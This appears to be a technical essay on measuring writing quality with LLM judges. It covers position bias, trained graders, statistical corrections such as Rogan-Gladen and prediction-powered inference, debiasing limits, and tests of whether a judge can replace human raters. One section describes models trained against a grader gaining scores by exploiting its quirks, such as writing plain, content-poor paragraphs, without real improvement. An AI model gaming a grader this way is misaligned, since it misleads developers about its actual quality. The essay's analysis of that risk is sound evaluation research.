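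The two benchmarks also differ in which texts they exclude. Reddit's writers range from beginners to very good amateurs, and LitBench includes their weak stories if they got at least 10 votes. WritingPreferenceBench leaves out texts with obvious faults, so the judge has to compare competent texts on originality and style.

The labels also differ, since upvotes combine the opinions of many readers and may be easier to predict than the verdict of three annotators. Fein and colleagues helped the judges by picking the most accurate of six prompts for each model family, and three of those prompts asked which story would get more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data may even have included some of the stories, since the test set starts in 2023 and the model came out in 2025.

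Newer judges have not clearly done better. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues tested eight judges on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench. Accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 got 53%.

Position bias explains some of these low results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice on 62% of the pairs when the order changed, and each reversal counts as half right. To reach its total of 58%, it must have been right on about 72% of the other pairs. Kimi K2.6 rarely reversed its choices, but the same calculation shows it was right on only 57% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same, so its low score comes from poor judgment rather than position bias.

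LLMs do better on the narrower question of whether a phrase is original. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers marked phrases in fiction as original or out of place. The strongest LLMs identified the original phrases far better than chance, but struggled to find the ones that didn't fit. The writers' examples of these include GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A judge with this weakness would reward ornate prose for unusual phrases without noticing when they don't fit.

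### Whose taste the grader learns

A trained grader learns the preferences of the people who labeled its data. In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students with a score of 7.5. The new grader gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and LLMs between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts were short. The gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but the researchers had trained the grader on data that gave award-winning authors full marks.

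The original LAMP grader did no better than chance on a different set of stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested graders and LLM judges on picking the best of four stories. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time and the LAMP grader 24%. The LAMP grader had been trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which may have prepared it poorly for whole stories.

The labels in that test also favor LLMs' preferences, because four LLMs chose most of the winners and people then checked their choices. Xia and colleagues' grader reached 75%, but an LLM had also labeled about half of its 100,000 training pairs. The LAMP grader may therefore have failed partly because it disagrees with LLMs, which it was trained to do.

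Accuracy also varies by genre, though less than some figures suggest. On WritingPreferenceBench, graders' accuracy on Chinese poetry ranged from 18% to 90%, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 11 pairs of poems, so 18% means two correct answers. The English results are more convincing, since 13 of the 14 LLM judges did worse than chance on scripts and none did on poetry. But all the judges saw the same two dozen or so scripts, so a few odd labels could have lowered all their scores.

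### Texts written to please the grader

Keeping the highest-scoring of many drafts partly rewards luck, as private testing on LMArena does. If the drafts' true quality and the grader's errors vary by the same amount, then on average half of the winner's lead is real and half is error. The nine writers' rankings show that picking from 20 revisions can still produce better text under these conditions.

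Training a model to raise a grader's score is riskier, as it was with the translation systems that developers tuned to learned metrics. Editors in LAMP often cut metaphors and explanations, so a model could score well by writing plain paragraphs with little content. A human writer who knew how the grader scores text could do the same. Moderate training can still help. Li and colleagues trained a small model for 100 steps to raise their grader's score, and it improved on three general benchmarks with other scoring methods.

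The risk grows when developers use the same votes for both training and testing. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small grader on LitBench with a single graphics card and used it to measure other models' creativity. If a developer had also trained one of those models to score well with a LitBench grader, its score could rise because it matched the habits of Reddit voters, or the grader's mistakes about them, without the model becoming more creative.

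## Correcting a model grader with a small human sample

Training a grader usually takes at least a thousand human judgments. With only a few hundred, a developer can leave an LLM judge unchanged and correct its totals to estimate what share of a model's texts people would call good. That estimate is often enough to compare models, although the correction doesn't change the verdict on any single text.

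### From the pass rate to the true rate

Suppose a judge passes or fails each of 10,000 texts by model A. Its hit rate, s, is the share of good texts that it passes, and t is the share of bad texts that it rejects. If p is the true share of good texts, the judge's pass rate is:

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

The first part counts the good texts that pass, and the second counts the bad texts that pass by mistake. Solving for p gives the correction:

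p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

People label a sample of the texts to estimate s and t. Suppose the judge passes 85% of the texts that people call good (s = 0.85), rejects 75% of those they call bad (t = 0.75), and passes 60% of the whole set (q = 0.60). Then the estimated share of good texts in the whole set is p = (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1) = 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58.

The raw pass rate was close to the true share of good texts only because the two kinds of error nearly canceled out. If 80% of one model's texts were good and 40% of another's were, the same judge would pass 73% of the first model's texts and 49% of the second's, reducing a 40-point lead to 24 points.

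Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on six older chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction removed most of the error in the chatbots' average win rates, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell two similar models apart.

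### Reusing one model's correction for another

Suppose the judge also passes 60% of model B's texts but is more lenient with B, rejecting only 65% of the bad ones. B's true rate is then 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, so A is 8 points better. A developer who measured s and t on A's texts and used them for both models would get 0.58 for each.

The error can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If B's pass rate were 62%, its true rate would be 54%, but applying A's correction would give 62%. B would then seem 3 points better than A when it is 4 points worse. Judges that favor their own writing, or machine prose in general, could easily cause such a gap in t.

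Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this failure with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The exam has an answer key, so the true difference is known. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
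|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction put the wrong model far ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. It made the raw error worse because it divides by s + t − 1, known as Youden's J, and dividing by a small number enlarges any error in s and t. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

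Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. On math, where Gemma led by only 0.3 points, the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

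The check also requires many human labels. In the example above, the developer would need about 325 bad texts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap in t, so people would have to label roughly 650 to 780 texts per model. With about 560 labels per model, they could detect the 8-point difference in quality without a judge. Sharing a correction therefore saves work only if the developer later uses it for many more models, but the judge could be unusually lenient or harsh with any of them.

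### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a different correction that makes no assumptions about the judge's errors:

Estimate = judge's average over all texts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the labeled texts

Suppose the judge passes 60% of model A's 10,000 texts, and people label a random 300 of them. They call 174 good (58%), while the judge passes 183 of the same 300 (61%). The judge's rate on the sample is 3 points higher than the human rate, so we subtract 3 points from 60% and estimate that people would call 57% of all the texts good.

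Because the 300 texts are a random sample, the average gap between their human and judge scores is an unbiased estimate of the gap over all 10,000, whatever mistakes the judge makes. Each model needs its own human labels so that the judge's leniency toward one model doesn't distort the comparison. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions fail to make the estimate more precise but don't make it invalid.

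Precision depends on the variance, which is approximately:

Variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), y is the human label, N is the number of texts the judge scored and n is the number people labeled. N can be very large, so the second part matters most. With human labels alone, the variance is Var(y)/n, so the judge helps only if the gap between its verdicts and the labels varies less than the labels do.

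A later version, PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the judge:

Estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average over all texts − judge's average over the labeled texts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ and a very large N, the estimate's variance is (1 − ρ²) × Var(y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels.

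### How many labels a judge saves

Suppose half of the texts are good, the judge errs equally often on good and bad ones, and the developer wants a margin of error of ±5 points. Reaching that margin without a judge takes about 384 human labels. The table shows how many labels are needed with a judge that has scored so many texts that N no longer matters.

| Judge's agreement with people | Correction with s and t | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Prediction-powered, best λ |
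|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 216 | 154 | 138 |
| 80% | 683 | 307 | 246 |
| 68% | 2,580 | 492 | 334 |

A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time saves nearly two thirds of the labels. For difficult comparisons, 68% agreement is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot answers. Such a judge saves about 50 labels at best, or $25 at MT-Bench's cost of 50 cents per vote. With λ fixed at 1, any judge below 75% agreement is worse than no judge, so developers should tune λ instead.

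The correction with s and t needs the most labels because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores what they show directly about the share of good texts. Lee and colleagues calculated when it beats human labels alone. If half of the texts are good, s and t must both be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier. In one of their examples, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points, partly because the true rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

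The advantage of using s and t is that the labels can come from an older set of texts. Suppose a developer has labels only for an earlier model, 30% of whose texts were good. The judge with s = 0.85 and t = 0.75 would have passed 43% of them, a gap of −13 points. Adding that gap to model A's pass rate gives 47%, below the true 58%, while the formula with s and t still gives 58% if the judge's error rates haven't changed. A developer who can label new texts doesn't need that assumption, because a random sample of the texts under test meets the main requirement of prediction-powered inference by design.

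Even then, a developer with a very weak judge has to rely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true value, possibly because the labeled questions differed from the rest, a difference that J does not measure.

### Choosing which texts people label

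A developer who hasn't collected labels yet can use the judge's scores to choose which texts people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted texts into ten bands by score, had people label the same share of each band, and averaged the human labels. This keeps the sample from having too many texts the judge scored high or low, and that imbalance is most of what a later correction would fix. With the bands, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, so the simple average of the labels is nearly as good and needs no formula for the judge's errors.

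Labeling more texts from some bands than from others can save more, but it can also backfire. If the judge is confident about a band, a developer may label few texts in it, even though people disagree with the judge about many of them. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested using a small labeled pilot sample to decide where the other labels should go. On a set of answers with cited evidence, a cautious version of this beat allocation by scores alone for 17 of 19 systems. On preference data, it beat the simple method in only one of eight tests. Reusing the pilot labels also made the results look too certain, since intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 88% to 94% of the time.

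*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings where the choice of which two models to compare next depends on earlier votes.

### When bias can't be separated from quality

Some developers try to correct a judge without any human labels, by adding length to the Bradley–Terry model and subtracting its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that this can't work if each text has its own strength. Leaving out position, their model is:

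Log-odds that text A beats text B = (θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

θ is quality, x is 1 for an elaborate text and 0 for a plain one, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Suppose the log-odds that an elaborate text beats a plain one are 1. The elaborate text could be better by 1 (with c = 0), or the texts could be equally good (with c = 1). Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate text and subtracting it from c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no number of verdicts can show which explanation is right. When Xu and colleagues collected up to 26 times as many comparisons, they learned nothing more about c.

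A program will still print a value for c, because it has a built-in assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The correction works where that is true. The researchers built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, correcting for elaboration raised the share of the five best answers that the ranking found from 50% to 82%. Several stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had already found all five without the correction. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

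LMArena's style control avoids the mathematical problem because it estimates a strength for each model rather than each text, and a model's answers vary in length. It can still remove credit that longer answers deserve.

Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to collect trusted verdicts on a few pairs and use the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more verdicts, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 60 sets of texts. But it allowed only 34% of helpful corrections with ten verdicts and 59% with 40.

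The other solution is to show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. The versions are then equal in quality, so any preference between them must come from c. This works only if the elaboration adds nothing that readers value. If an extra example makes an explanation clearer, the test will count the judge's correct preference as bias.

### DIAL: combining 21 judges with human votes

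Position bias is easier to separate from quality, because a program can show the same two texts in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, used this in a method that combines many LLM judges with a few human comparisons:

1. It estimates each judge's position bias and removes it.
2. It finds the ranking that the judges have in common.
3. It fits that ranking to the human comparisons, with a weight that sets how much the LLM verdicts count.

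The program chooses the weight by estimating how well each option would predict an unseen human comparison. If the judges are misleading, it tends to choose a lower weight, and the human votes can then change the ranking itself. DIAL adapts this weight but doesn't choose which texts people should label.

The researchers collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of chatbot answers. Ranking the 20 models on Chatbot Arena from human votes alone requires estimating 19 differences in strength. If the judges' common ranking is right, the votes are needed to estimate only one number, which stretches or shrinks the gaps between models. DIAL agreed well with a separate set of human votes even when it learned from few human comparisons. With fewer than 800 comparisons, a Bradley–Terry ranking from human votes alone sometimes had no finite solution, as happens when a model wins all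 its comparisons.

With DIAL limited to 2,000 LLM verdicts, the adaptive version improved as human votes were added, but a version that kept the judges' ranking fixed hardly improved. This difference matters if the judges share a bias, such as one toward machine-written prose, because their common ranking then includes the bias and only human votes can correct it.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

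Correction requires new labels for each evaluation. A developer may instead want to know whether the judge is good enough to take a person's place. The alternative annotator test, proposed by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares the judge with at least three people on 50 to 100 texts:

1. Leave out one person and check, for each text, whether that person or the judge is closer to the other raters.
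2. Count the judge as the winner over that person if it is closer, or equally close, often enough to pass a significance test.
3. Repeat this for every person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Because a judge is cheaper than human annotators, the significance test lets it pass even if it is somewhat worse than they are. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 20 percentage points against experts and 10 against crowdworkers.

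Suppose three editors give a summary 2, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it 3. Whichever editor is left out, the judge is closer to the other two than that editor is, so it beats all three even though none of them gave a 3. That is reasonable if the panel's average is the standard, but it can reward a judge for staying near the middle. On SummEval, Mistral 7B was at least as close as a person on 62% of the ratings, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. For GPT-4o, the figures were 48% and 0.54. The researchers attribute this mismatch partly to the lopsided distribution of the scores.

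None of the six models passed on SummEval or MT-Bench with a plain prompt. When the prompt included four examples with human scores, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval.

The test requires the same people to rate all the texts, and in many collections they didn't. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%.

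With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, which rose to 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1.

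Passing either test shows that the judge's ratings are consistent with people's across the whole set of texts, but the judge could still make errors at different rates on different models. For example, it might reject 75% of model A's bad texts but only 65% of model B's, so a comparison of models of similar quality would still need correction.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that any disagreement between people has already been resolved. But people also have a hit rate and a rejection rate. If 70% of a model's texts are good and raters mislabel 10% of both good and bad texts, they will call 66% good. Prediction-powered inference will then give a result near 66%, and more labels will narrow the interval without moving the estimate closer to 70%.

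Who supplies the labels can matter even more. On SummEval, only the experts' scores separated the systems, so the same judge's corrected scores would differ greatly between systems if the correction used the experts' labels, and hardly at all if it used the crowdworkers'.
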